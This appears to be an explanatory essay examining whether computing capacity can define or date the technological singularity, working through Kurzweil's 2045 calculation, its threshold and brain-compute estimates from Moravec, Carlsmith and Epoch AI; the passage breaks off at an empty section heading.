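# Is raw computing capacity the right measure of when a technological singularity occurs?

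## What a singularity is, and what a measure of it has to do

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast or so deep that unaided humans can no longer follow or predict it. In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would come in 2045. He chose that year because he expected the computing capacity built during it to be a billion times that of all human brains combined.

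People have long disputed whether a quantity of computation can date the singularity, and the question has recently become less academic. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". In July Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that it had arrived. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compares these remarks and finds that they use the same vocabulary for several different positions. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports the scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that none of the executives had defined the singularity. Anyone who wants to show that they are right, or nineteen years early, needs a definition and then a way to measure whether it has been met.

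### Four meanings of the word

The oldest definition still in use does not contain the word "singularity". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

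Good, a British statistician, did not include a number of operations in this definition. He did compare the neurons of the human cortex (about five billion, on his figures) with the pulse rates he expected of large computers by 1980, and concluded that his machine would probably need a vast number of parts working in parallel. But he did not insist on this. Neurons are unreliable and the brain compensates partly through redundancy, so he allowed that a computer built from reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than a brain performs.

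The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did the most to attach the word "singularity" to the idea. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept Good's mechanism but emphasized prediction. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded". He knew the problem from science fiction, where writers who extrapolated carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe. His version required superhuman intelligence, which could come from computers, networks of computers together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, technology would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

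A limit to prediction depends on who is predicting, a point Kurzweil stresses. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines, so only those who decline would be unable to follow what happens. Unlike Vinge, he also thinks we can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. His definition has been fairly stable since. Penguin's description of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives the date as 2045, but it now refers to people connecting their brains to AI and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold. Both that multiplier and what it multiplies differ from those in the 2005 book.

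The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x as x approaches zero. If x is the number of years left until some date, then y is 0.5 with two years left, 1 with one year, 2 with six months and 4 with three months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y has no finite value on the date itself. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, has a constant doubling time and is finite on every date. The "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil sees in some technologies, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also stays finite on every date.

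Kurzweil concedes that, in strict mathematics, the growth rates he forecasts stay finite and there is no rupture. A curve like 1/x would itself have supplied a date for the singularity, but an exponential does not. Kurzweil says such trends become noticeable at a "knee" in the curve, but the position of the knee depends on the graph's vertical scale. The threshold therefore has to come from outside the curve, and Kurzweil takes it from a comparison with human brains.

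The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a loose sense of the term (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's explosion with or without the infinity. He thinks the strict kind is physically out of reach because relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy all set limits. Technology might change faster than most people can follow without any machine surpassing us at everything, or machines might surpass us at everything and then level off. A measure that suits one sense can therefore fail completely for another.

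### Operations, chips and algorithms

The computing capacity of a set of machines is the number of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that they can perform each second. Kurzweil measures capacity in calculations per second (cps), for brains as well as computers. AI engineers today usually use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where a floating-point operation is one on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A larger unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 binary digits.

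An algorithm is the procedure that the operations follow, and a better one can make up for much slower hardware. Suppose a program has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. It can read down from the top, which may take up to a million comparisons. Or it can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty. If the name is near the end of the list, the second program on an old machine will finish before the first on a machine ten thousand times as fast.

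Hardware and software can therefore improve separately. Hardware improves when manufacturers make chips faster, cheaper or more numerous. Software improves when somebody finds a procedure that needs fewer operations or does something no earlier procedure could do.

Engineers create a modern AI model by running a learning algorithm on many examples, rather than by writing out by hand the procedure for a task such as translating a sentence. This computation, called training, adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs are good. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. The same chips can often do either job. The amount of useful thinking a given stock of chips produces therefore depends on how their owners divide them between training and inference, and on how good the algorithms are for each.

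Kurzweil also separates hardware from software. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), a set of questions and answers about the book, he gives a hardware requirement for matching one brain. He reports that informed observers had mostly come to accept it and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms. He expected researchers to find these algorithms by reverse-engineering the brain, and to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Chalmers was less confident. He thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. Vinge had already guessed that writing the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

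### Defining, signalling, dating

People use a measure of the singularity for three purposes, and much of the argument about Kurzweil goes wrong by confusing them. A measure can define the event, so that reaching a certain value is the singularity. It can indicate that the event is near or under way. Or it can be used to predict the event's date, by extending a trend to the year it crosses some level.

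Childbirth has all three. Delivery of the baby defines the event, contractions signal it, and a count of forty weeks from the last menstrual period predicts its date. If the baby is late, the woman has not given birth at forty weeks, and the error is in the predicted date rather than in the definition of birth.

Vinge's paper has the same division. He defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence and lists symptoms that would signal it: automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He bases his date, between 2005 and 2030, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. So Kurzweil is not alone in extrapolating from hardware, and doing so does not commit anyone to defining the singularity by hardware.

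Kurzweil's wording follows this pattern closely. His criterion for the singularity is a transformation, and he judges computing capacity against it. Asked in the questions and answers what the singularity is, he replies that machines will redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle until technical progress outruns unenhanced human intelligence. He gives no figure until the next question, which is when it will occur. There he names 2045 and brings in the factor of a billion, but he still describes the event as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a research project on the future of AI, shows that on his figures the capacity made each year would already match that of all living human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil declines to call that the singularity because it does not yet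 expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

He does blur the distinction between intelligence and computing capacity in one place. In his sentence about 2045, he describes "nonbiological intelligence" as a billion times more powerful, but he bases this on a calculation of computing capacity. Elsewhere he denies that the two are the same. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that computer capacity enables intelligence but is not the only thing that determines it, and AI Impacts quotes a later passage in which he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". If capacity and intelligence were the same, a billionfold rise in capacity would be a transformation by definition.

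A critic who objects that computation is not intelligence is therefore attacking a definition that Kurzweil rejects, even if his wording encourages that reading. His date for the singularity is easier to challenge, because it assumes that the hardware trend will continue, that the transformation will happen at some level of capacity, and that the software will be ready by the time the hardware reaches that level. He could be wrong about any of these and still be right about what a singularity is.

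### Four tests

Capacity is only one candidate measure, and the same four questions should be asked of it and its rivals. How much a failure on any of them matters depends on whether the measure is meant to define the singularity or to date it. A definition is bad if it doesn't match what people mean, but a measure used for dating can count something else entirely, as the forty-week count of pregnancy does, as long as what it counts tracks the event.

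A measure of the singularity has to track what people mean by the event. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses the term to mean a drastic rise in the pace of science and technology. He argues from research results: AI's contributions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI operates remotely. A count of chips is only indirect evidence of a singularity in Clark's sense, or in Good's, which depends on what a machine can do.

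A threshold can mark a real change, as 0 °C does for water, or it can be just a round number, like 100,000 kilometres on a car's odometer. AI Impacts suspects that the billion is just a round number. It sees no clear reason why the transformation should wait until the mid-2040s if yearly production of computing capacity would match all human brains in the early 2030s, though it grants that the figure might serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. Good's threshold looks sounder, because once machines were better than people at designing machines, progress would no longer have to wait for human designers. It may be less sharp than it sounds, though, since self-improvement could come in degrees. Shivam treats self-improvement by AI as all-or-nothing, yet quotes a 2025 essay in which Altman claims only a "larval version" of it.

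The third question is whether anyone can observe the measure early enough to act on it. Vinge expected the decisive step to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who took it, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in remarks reported by The Week, comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. Someone who falls through is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet everything still seems the same to them. If they are right, a definition could be correct but have no practical use. Capacity has an advantage here because chips are physical goods that companies make, sell and plug in.

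Last, a measure should not rise while nothing important happens, and Vinge described how computing capacity might do that. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, we might end up with very powerful hardware that engineers could not improve any further, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Good's remark about redundancy suggests that a measure of capacity could also miss a singularity. If a brain performs many more operations than intelligence requires, someone with a better algorithm could build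 Good's ultraintelligent machine on existing chips, in a year with no unusual change in computing capacity.

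## How the 2045 date is calculated, and why the threshold is a billion

Kurzweil's calculation uses four numbers and is simple enough to check by hand. The price of computing and the amount people spend on it in a year give the computing capacity the world adds that year. The capacity of one human brain and the number of brains give the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil divides the added computing capacity by the capacity of humanity and dates the singularity to the year in which the result reaches a billion.

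### The arithmetic

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s. He estimated that the world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005 and expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. That is a billion (10^9) times $1,000, so the machines bought in one year would perform about 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps. AI Impacts lays out these steps with page references, and its figures match the book.

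He allowed 10^16 cps per human brain, a figure he reached by scaling up from simulations of small brain regions, and assumed a round ten billion people. The total is also 10^26 cps, so the new machines built in a single year in the early 2030s would match all human brains combined. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars would then buy 10^35 cps, a billion times the human total.

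| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $1,000 buys (cps) | 10^17, perhaps 10^20 | 10^26 |
| Spending in the year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Capacity made in the year (cps) | 10^26 to 10^29 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains (cps) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Machines made in the year, as a multiple of all brains | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion |

The higher figures for the early 2030s depend on two efficiencies that Kurzweil thought likely: designing chips for one repetitive kind of calculation, and using the idle time of computers on the Internet. Without them, his forecast contains an odd jump. To get from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years, the capacity that $1,000 buys would have to grow almost fivefold every year, whereas he estimated that it was doubling each year in 2005. Starting from 10^20, it would have to grow a little less than threefold a year, which is much closer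 to his other forecasts. The mid-2040s figure therefore fits better with the optimistic figure of 10^20 for the early 2030s. But on that figure, each year's machines would already have a thousand times the capacity of humanity more than a decade before his singularity.

Kurzweil counts one year's production of computing capacity in this calculation, although he wants to compare all machines with all brains. AI Impacts expects one year's production to be fairly similar to the capacity of all existing machines if computers last only a few years.

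### Knowledge, spending and the double exponential

The date depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, and Kurzweil offers a theory of that in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is what he calls world knowledge, by which he means knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that

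V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

where c1 and c2 are constants and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. In the first equation, the power of computers is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build them. In the second, people learn faster when they have better computers. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W0e^(c1c2t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. If c1c2 is 0.69 a year, knowledge doubles every year, and so does V.

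In this model, computing capacity per dollar (V) depends on knowledge (W). If nobody learned anything new, V would stay the same no matter how many machines people bought. V is therefore an indirect measure of what engineers know, and a practical one, because people can measure V but have no unit for W.

Kurzweil regards the first equation as cautious. He argues that separate inventions multiply one another's effects, so a new circuit technology and a better processor design that each double V would together quadruple it, while the equation only adds their effects. One of his examples, the fast Fourier transform, doesn't fit his definition of V. This algorithm reduces the number of operations needed to split a signal into its component frequencies, but it doesn't make a computer perform more operations per second.

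A plain exponential didn't fit the history. For an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. To explain the shortening he brings in N, the resources people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

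N = c3e^(c4t)

Learning now depends on all the computation people buy, N multiplied by V, so dW/dt = c2NV. Substituting as before gives dW/dt = c1c2c3e^(c4t)W, and the solution is

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)e^(c4t)]

This is a double exponential, with one exponential sitting in the exponent of another. (The 2001 essay has a different solution, in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The appendix corrects it.)

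Suppose knowledge doubles every two years at a given level of spending. If spending doubles, knowledge doubles every year, and if spending doubles again, every six months. Spending always takes the same number of years to double, so the doubling time of knowledge halves at regular intervals but never reaches zero. Unlike 1/x, the curve therefore never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil considered growth laws that become infinite but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the trends so far. His curve stays finite because spending in his model follows a fixed trend set outside it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions this assumption. Sandberg sees no clear reason why spending should not rise with knowledge, in which case the curve would become infinite at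 a finite date.

Kurzweil's model, as he wrote it, contains no date. It also has no variable for intelligence or social change, so the threshold cannot be derived from it.

The model also fits Kurzweil's own figures poorly. In the equations, the growth rate of V, computing power per dollar, rises in proportion to spending. Kurzweil expected spending to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which would cut the doubling time of V from a year to about five weeks. But on the curve he fitted to the historical data, the doubling time in 2030 is still ten months. The growth rate on that curve rises only 3.4-fold in a century, so if the equations were right, spending on computation would have risen only 3.4-fold over the whole twentieth century. The equations leave out something that must slow progress as budgets grow, most likely that further improvements get harder to find. They show how growth could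 accelerate, but the appendix's dates come from the fitted curve.

### The fitted curve

The curve in the appendix gives S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, for any year:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the term raised to a power in the formula equals 1, so the whole exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys 10^−5 calculations per second (cps), or roughly one calculation a day. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion cps. The curve is a double exponential because the part of the exponent before the −11 is multiplied by 3.4 every century, whereas the exponent of an ordinary exponential rises by the same amount every century.

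The curve fits the past well. Its doubling time is 2.8 years in 1930, two years in 1958 and about fourteen months in 2000, close to the doubling times Kurzweil found in his 49 machines. Extended forward, the curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second (cps) for $1,000, the capacity of one human brain, in about 2023, and 10^26 cps, the capacity of all human brains, in about 2049.

In the main text, Kurzweil puts the second of these in the mid-2040s. On the fitted curve in the appendix, $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^24 cps in 2045, a fortieth of what is needed, and a trillion dollars buys about 24 million times the capacity of humanity. The curve reaches the billionfold threshold in 2049. The special-purpose chips he hoped for could make up the factor of forty, and four years is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead.

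Several of his inputs are loose, but on this curve they barely change the dates. He gives yearly spending as more than $10^11 in the main text and as "already about one trillion dollars" in the appendix, and a tenfold change in spending moves the date by about two years. He also holds spending at $10^12 from 2030 into the 2040s, although his model has it growing exponentially. If it kept growing at the rate he expected before 2030, the date would move from 2049 to 2047. In the 2001 essay he used the same curve with 2 × 10^16 cps per brain, twice the later figure, and still got 2023 and 2049, because doubling the estimate delays the dates by less than a year.

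The threshold is just as easy to change. The next table keeps spending at $10^12 a year and the human total at 10^26 cps, and varies only the multiple that counts as a singularity. The last column shows how much earlier or later than the billionfold threshold each one would be reached if capacity per dollar grew steadily by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate it doubles about every two years, the pace Kurzweil found for the 1950s and early 1960s.

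| Machines made in the year, as a multiple of all brains | Capacity that $1,000 must buy (cps) | Year on the fitted curve | Distance from the billion at a steady 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^17 | 2026 | 62 years earlier |
| 1,000 | 10^20 | 2034 | 41 years earlier |
| 1 million | 10^23 | 2042 | 21 years earlier |
| 1 billion | 10^26 | 2049 | – |
| 1 trillion | 10^29 | 2055 | 21 years later |

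On the fitted curve, raising the threshold from a million to a trillion moves the date by thirteen years, from 2042 to 2055. If capacity per dollar grows at a steady 1.4-fold a year, the same change moves the date by about 41 years, since 1.4 to the 41st power is about a million. If capacity per dollar doubled every year, the date would move by about 20 years.

Kurzweil presents this insensitivity as a strength. In the 2001 essay, he writes that changing the estimate of brain capacity by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. In the book, he calculates that if his estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The arithmetic is fair, but it depends on his expectation that computing will improve so quickly that almost any threshold gives a date around the middle of the century. If computing improves more slowly,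 people who agree about every fact but choose different thresholds will get dates decades apart.

The date also depends on the acceleration. In 2000 the fitted curve was rising about 1.8-fold a year. If growth had stayed at that rate, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until about 2066. The assumption that growth will keep accelerating therefore brings Kurzweil's forecast forward by seventeen or eighteen years.

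### Why a billion?

AI Impacts asks why the transformation should come so long after parity. Kurzweil's only answer is that parity would not expand our intelligence enough. This restates his conclusion, since he does not say how much expansion would be enough or how he knows.

His other remarks in the same passage support an earlier date. He thinks machines with the same capacity as our brains would be more powerful, because they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and the ability to share skills. They could also run at full capacity all the time, whereas he thinks humanity makes poor use of its 10^26 cps. If he is right, the machines made in a single year of the early 2030s would together be more powerful than all of humanity, and so would those made the following year. Software does not explain the later date, because he expected it to be ready by the end of the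 2020s.

AI Impacts points out that machines can have some advantages over people without being better overall. A critic who doubts the machines could use this as a reason to set the threshold well above parity, but Kurzweil can't easily use it because he is confident that the machines will be better.

The best argument for a threshold of a billion is that it leaves a margin for error. Even if a brain performs a thousand times more calculations than Kurzweil allows, and only one machine in a thousand does anything resembling thought, the machines made in his threshold year would still outdo humanity a thousandfold. But this margin supports only the upper bound that AI Impacts was willing to grant, which is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's. If his forecasts hold, it gives a reason to think that something disruptive will have happened by 2045, but no reason to expect it in 2045 rather than 2035.

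Kurzweil has not used one multiple consistently. In the same chapter in which he sets the threshold at a billion, he describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". Penguin advertised the 2024 sequel with a third figure, a millionfold. These figures don't strictly contradict one another, because they don't all multiply the same thing. But the date stayed at 2045 when the advertised factor fell from a billion to a million, although on his own curve that change would move the date by about seven years. This suggests that he had settled on the 2040s and used a large round number to convey how different he expected them to be, rather than deriving the date from the factor.

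### Whether an exponential has a special point

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a more radical objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argues that exponential growth contains no special point, so no choice of threshold could be right. An exponential curve drawn on ordinary graph paper seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes part of the flat stretch, and the steep rise appears at the new edge. Someone who drew the graph in 1800 would have seen the steep rise at 1800. The essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* makes the same point, that every part of an exponential curve looks much like every other part.

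Kelly also uses one of Kurzweil's own charts, on which major events in the history of life and technology fall along a straight line as the gaps between them shrink. Kurzweil had ended the line about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, it seemed to show the singularity happening immediately. Kelly takes this as confirmation that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

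Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, rightly rejects Drum's extension. Both axes of that chart are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures time backwards from the present, so the line will reach "now" whenever anyone draws it. Kurzweil says such charts show only that change has accelerated, and that a trend can be extended only when time is on a linear scale. His curve for the price of computing uses a linear time scale, so this part of Kelly's argument does not affect the 2045 calculation.

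Kurzweil concedes the main point, that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but he says its effects become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". His example is the Internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and it changed the world.

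This is a good answer to the claim that a smooth curve can't have an important point on it, because the importance comes from comparison with something off the curve, in this case the number of people and businesses there were to connect. Sandberg describes an even simpler case, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays level. The moment when machines pass humans matters even though nothing accelerates, and it may come as a surprise because people notice differences in intelligence mostly near their own level.

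But Kurzweil's answer to Kelly doesn't help explain the choice of a billion, and it makes AI Impacts' question harder to answer. Nobody worked out from the Arpanet's growth curve that 10 million nodes would be the level that mattered, because people looked up the number only after they saw the effects. And if a point on a curve is special because of a comparison with something outside the curve, the obvious point on Kurzweil's is where machines match brains, since he compares machines with brains.

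Kurzweil's fitted curve is a double exponential, so the growth rate itself rises, but this doesn't single out a date in the 2040s. The doubling time on the curve falls from about fourteen months in 2000 to a little over eight months in 2045. If the singularity is the point at which change becomes too fast to follow, hardware that improves less than twice as fast as it did in 2000 doesn't seem to meet that definition. Kurzweil separately estimates that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, but he doesn't use this estimate to calculate 2045, and relies instead on the amount of computing capacity to speed up change.

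Kurzweil also says that Kelly has misread the metaphor. "Singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, the boundary past which outsiders cannot see, and nothing is infinite there. The comparison suits Kurzweil's claim, which was only that the future would be hard to see into. But a physicist can calculate where an event horizon lies from the mass of the black hole, and nothing in Kurzweil's argument corresponds to the mass. The comparison also fits what Kelly calls his most important point, that people living through such a transition would not notice it. Kelly suggests that the first people to speak did not experience the invention of language as an event and could have recognised it only afterwards. Kurzweil does not address this point in his reply.

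At the end of his reply, Kurzweil agrees with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". If so, 2045 is at best a label for a period, which would have to last about 23 years. On Kurzweil's own curve, the computing capacity of the machines built in a single year takes that long to grow from matching that of all human brains to a billion times as much, even with computing improving faster every year.

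## Turning a brain into calculations per second

A brain's computing speed has to be estimated, and researchers have mostly done this in two ways. They work out how much computation it takes to do the job of a small piece of brain and scale that up to the whole brain, or they count the signals that pass between nerve cells. Kurzweil has used both methods, and his estimates range from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second.

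### Scaling up and counting

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing capacity by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing the retina's job takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

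The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec counts 100 million neurons (nerve cells) in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, only 1,000 times as many. If he had scaled by neurons instead of size, he would have got 10^12 calculations per second. In a later restatement quoted by the Foresight Institute, he scaled by weight, got a ratio of 75,000 and kept the round figure of 10^14.

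Moravec also checked his figure against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did work that would have taken a general-purpose computer 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But the check is weak, because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

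Kurzweil's lower figures come from the same kind of scaling, as Joseph Carlsmith (2020) recounts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Work on how the brain locates sounds gave him 10^14 cps. A simulation of 10^4 neurons from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed 10^8 cps, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying that by 10^11 neurons gave him 10^15 cps. He bases his dates on a higher figure, 10^16 cps.

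For his 1999 book he had counted signals instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His highest figure, 10^19, comes from a longer version of this product. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 transactions per second per connection and 10^3 calculations per transaction. The last factor accounts for nonlinearities, the ways in which signals arriving at a neuron do more than add up. In a 2012 book he went back down to 10^14 by estimating the computation needed to imitate small repeated circuits in the cortex.

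Carlsmith, who wrote his review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts. Besides scaling and counting, he considers a limit from physics. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most about 10^22 irreversible operations a second. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

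Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as rough, and there is good reason to. Many of the published estimates agree partly because they share a method, multiplying connections by firing rates, so if that method is wrong, they are all wrong. Neuroscientists also lack even a small working example to check the estimates against. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

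The next table puts each estimate through the calculation behind the 2045 date, with Kurzweil's other figures unchanged.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Year on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10^13 | 2042 |
| Moravec, from the retina; Kurzweil, from hearing and from cortical circuits | 10^14 | 2044 |
| Carlsmith, best guess; Kurzweil, from the cerebellum | 10^15 | 2046 |
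| Kurzweil, figure used for his dates | 10^16 | 2049 |
| Carlsmith, high end of plausible range | 10^17 | 2051 |
| Kurzweil, with nonlinearities | 10^19 | 2055 |

Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's calculations per second differ by a factor of 100,000. That difference moves the date by 11 years on his curve, or by 34 years if computing per dollar grew at a steady 40% a year.

### Whether an operation is a common unit

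The table treats a computer instruction, a calculation and a floating-point operation as the same thing. It also assumes that a brain has some definite number of them. Carlsmith doubts that it does, and compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river. But that number isn't a property of the steel bridge, and studying the steel bridge won't reveal the smallest number that would be enough.

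The conversion also depends on whether the computer is imitating the brain or the reverse. Moravec rates a brain at 10^14 instructions per second when a computer has to imitate it, but at less than one instruction per second when a person has to imitate a computer by doing general-purpose calculations. The two ratings differ by more than fourteen orders of magnitude.

To date a singularity, we only need to know how much computing power would do a brain's work. The answer depends on how closely the machine is meant to copy the brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that their figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation favoured levels of detail that require between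 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. That range might be right for copying a particular person, but it is probably far too high for a machine that only has to do the same work, which is what matters for the 2045 date.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a computer has an advantage over a brain that performs the same total number of operations. He points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can always work through a parallel machine's operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't in general speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Yudkowsky concludes that a good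 enough programmer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs.

I find no answer to this in principle, but it depends on the programmer.

 

Carlsmith's figures assume enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep every operation useful. In practice, a chip that lacks either can also lose much of its advantage.

### Whether a brain's operations do a brain's work

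Carlsmith's best guess is that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain given the right software, which may be very hard to create. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times that estimate, but nobody could make it do the work of one brain. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that AI with human abilities would come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI with human abilities did not arrive with them.

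An estimate of a trained brain's speed also leaves out the computation needed to train it. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but its training took 10^19, a billion times as many.

By 2025 AI programs did some jobs well enough for researchers to test the conversion directly. The research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it used for inference, and got two very different answers. One came from comparing the chips' computing capacity with a brain's. Epoch AI estimated that the chips performed about 10^25 floating-point operations a day. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so the chips did as much computation as about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

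Epoch AI's preferred method counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rather than calculations in the brain. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate it could replace 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

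Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own. This is an error, because its figure of 7 million is only 70 times the brain-based 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded 116,000. Some of that gap comes from comparing brains that run all day with workers who stop after eight hours. If each brain also works only eight hours a day, the same number of operations is equivalent to about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to 20-fold.

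A gap of a factor of 20 is not serious for numbers this rough. Seven million workers would mean about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker during working hours, which is within Carlsmith's plausible range. On this evidence, the conversion gives a tolerable order-of-magnitude estimate for the tasks GPT-5 could do.

Epoch AI stresses that the 7 million could not have taken over 7 million jobs, because people could do many things that AI programs in 2025 could not do with any amount of inference computation. At the other extreme, GPT-5 translated text using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thinking. A single rate per brain therefore hides enormous variation between tasks in the number of operations needed to replace an hour of human work.

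### Whether brains add up

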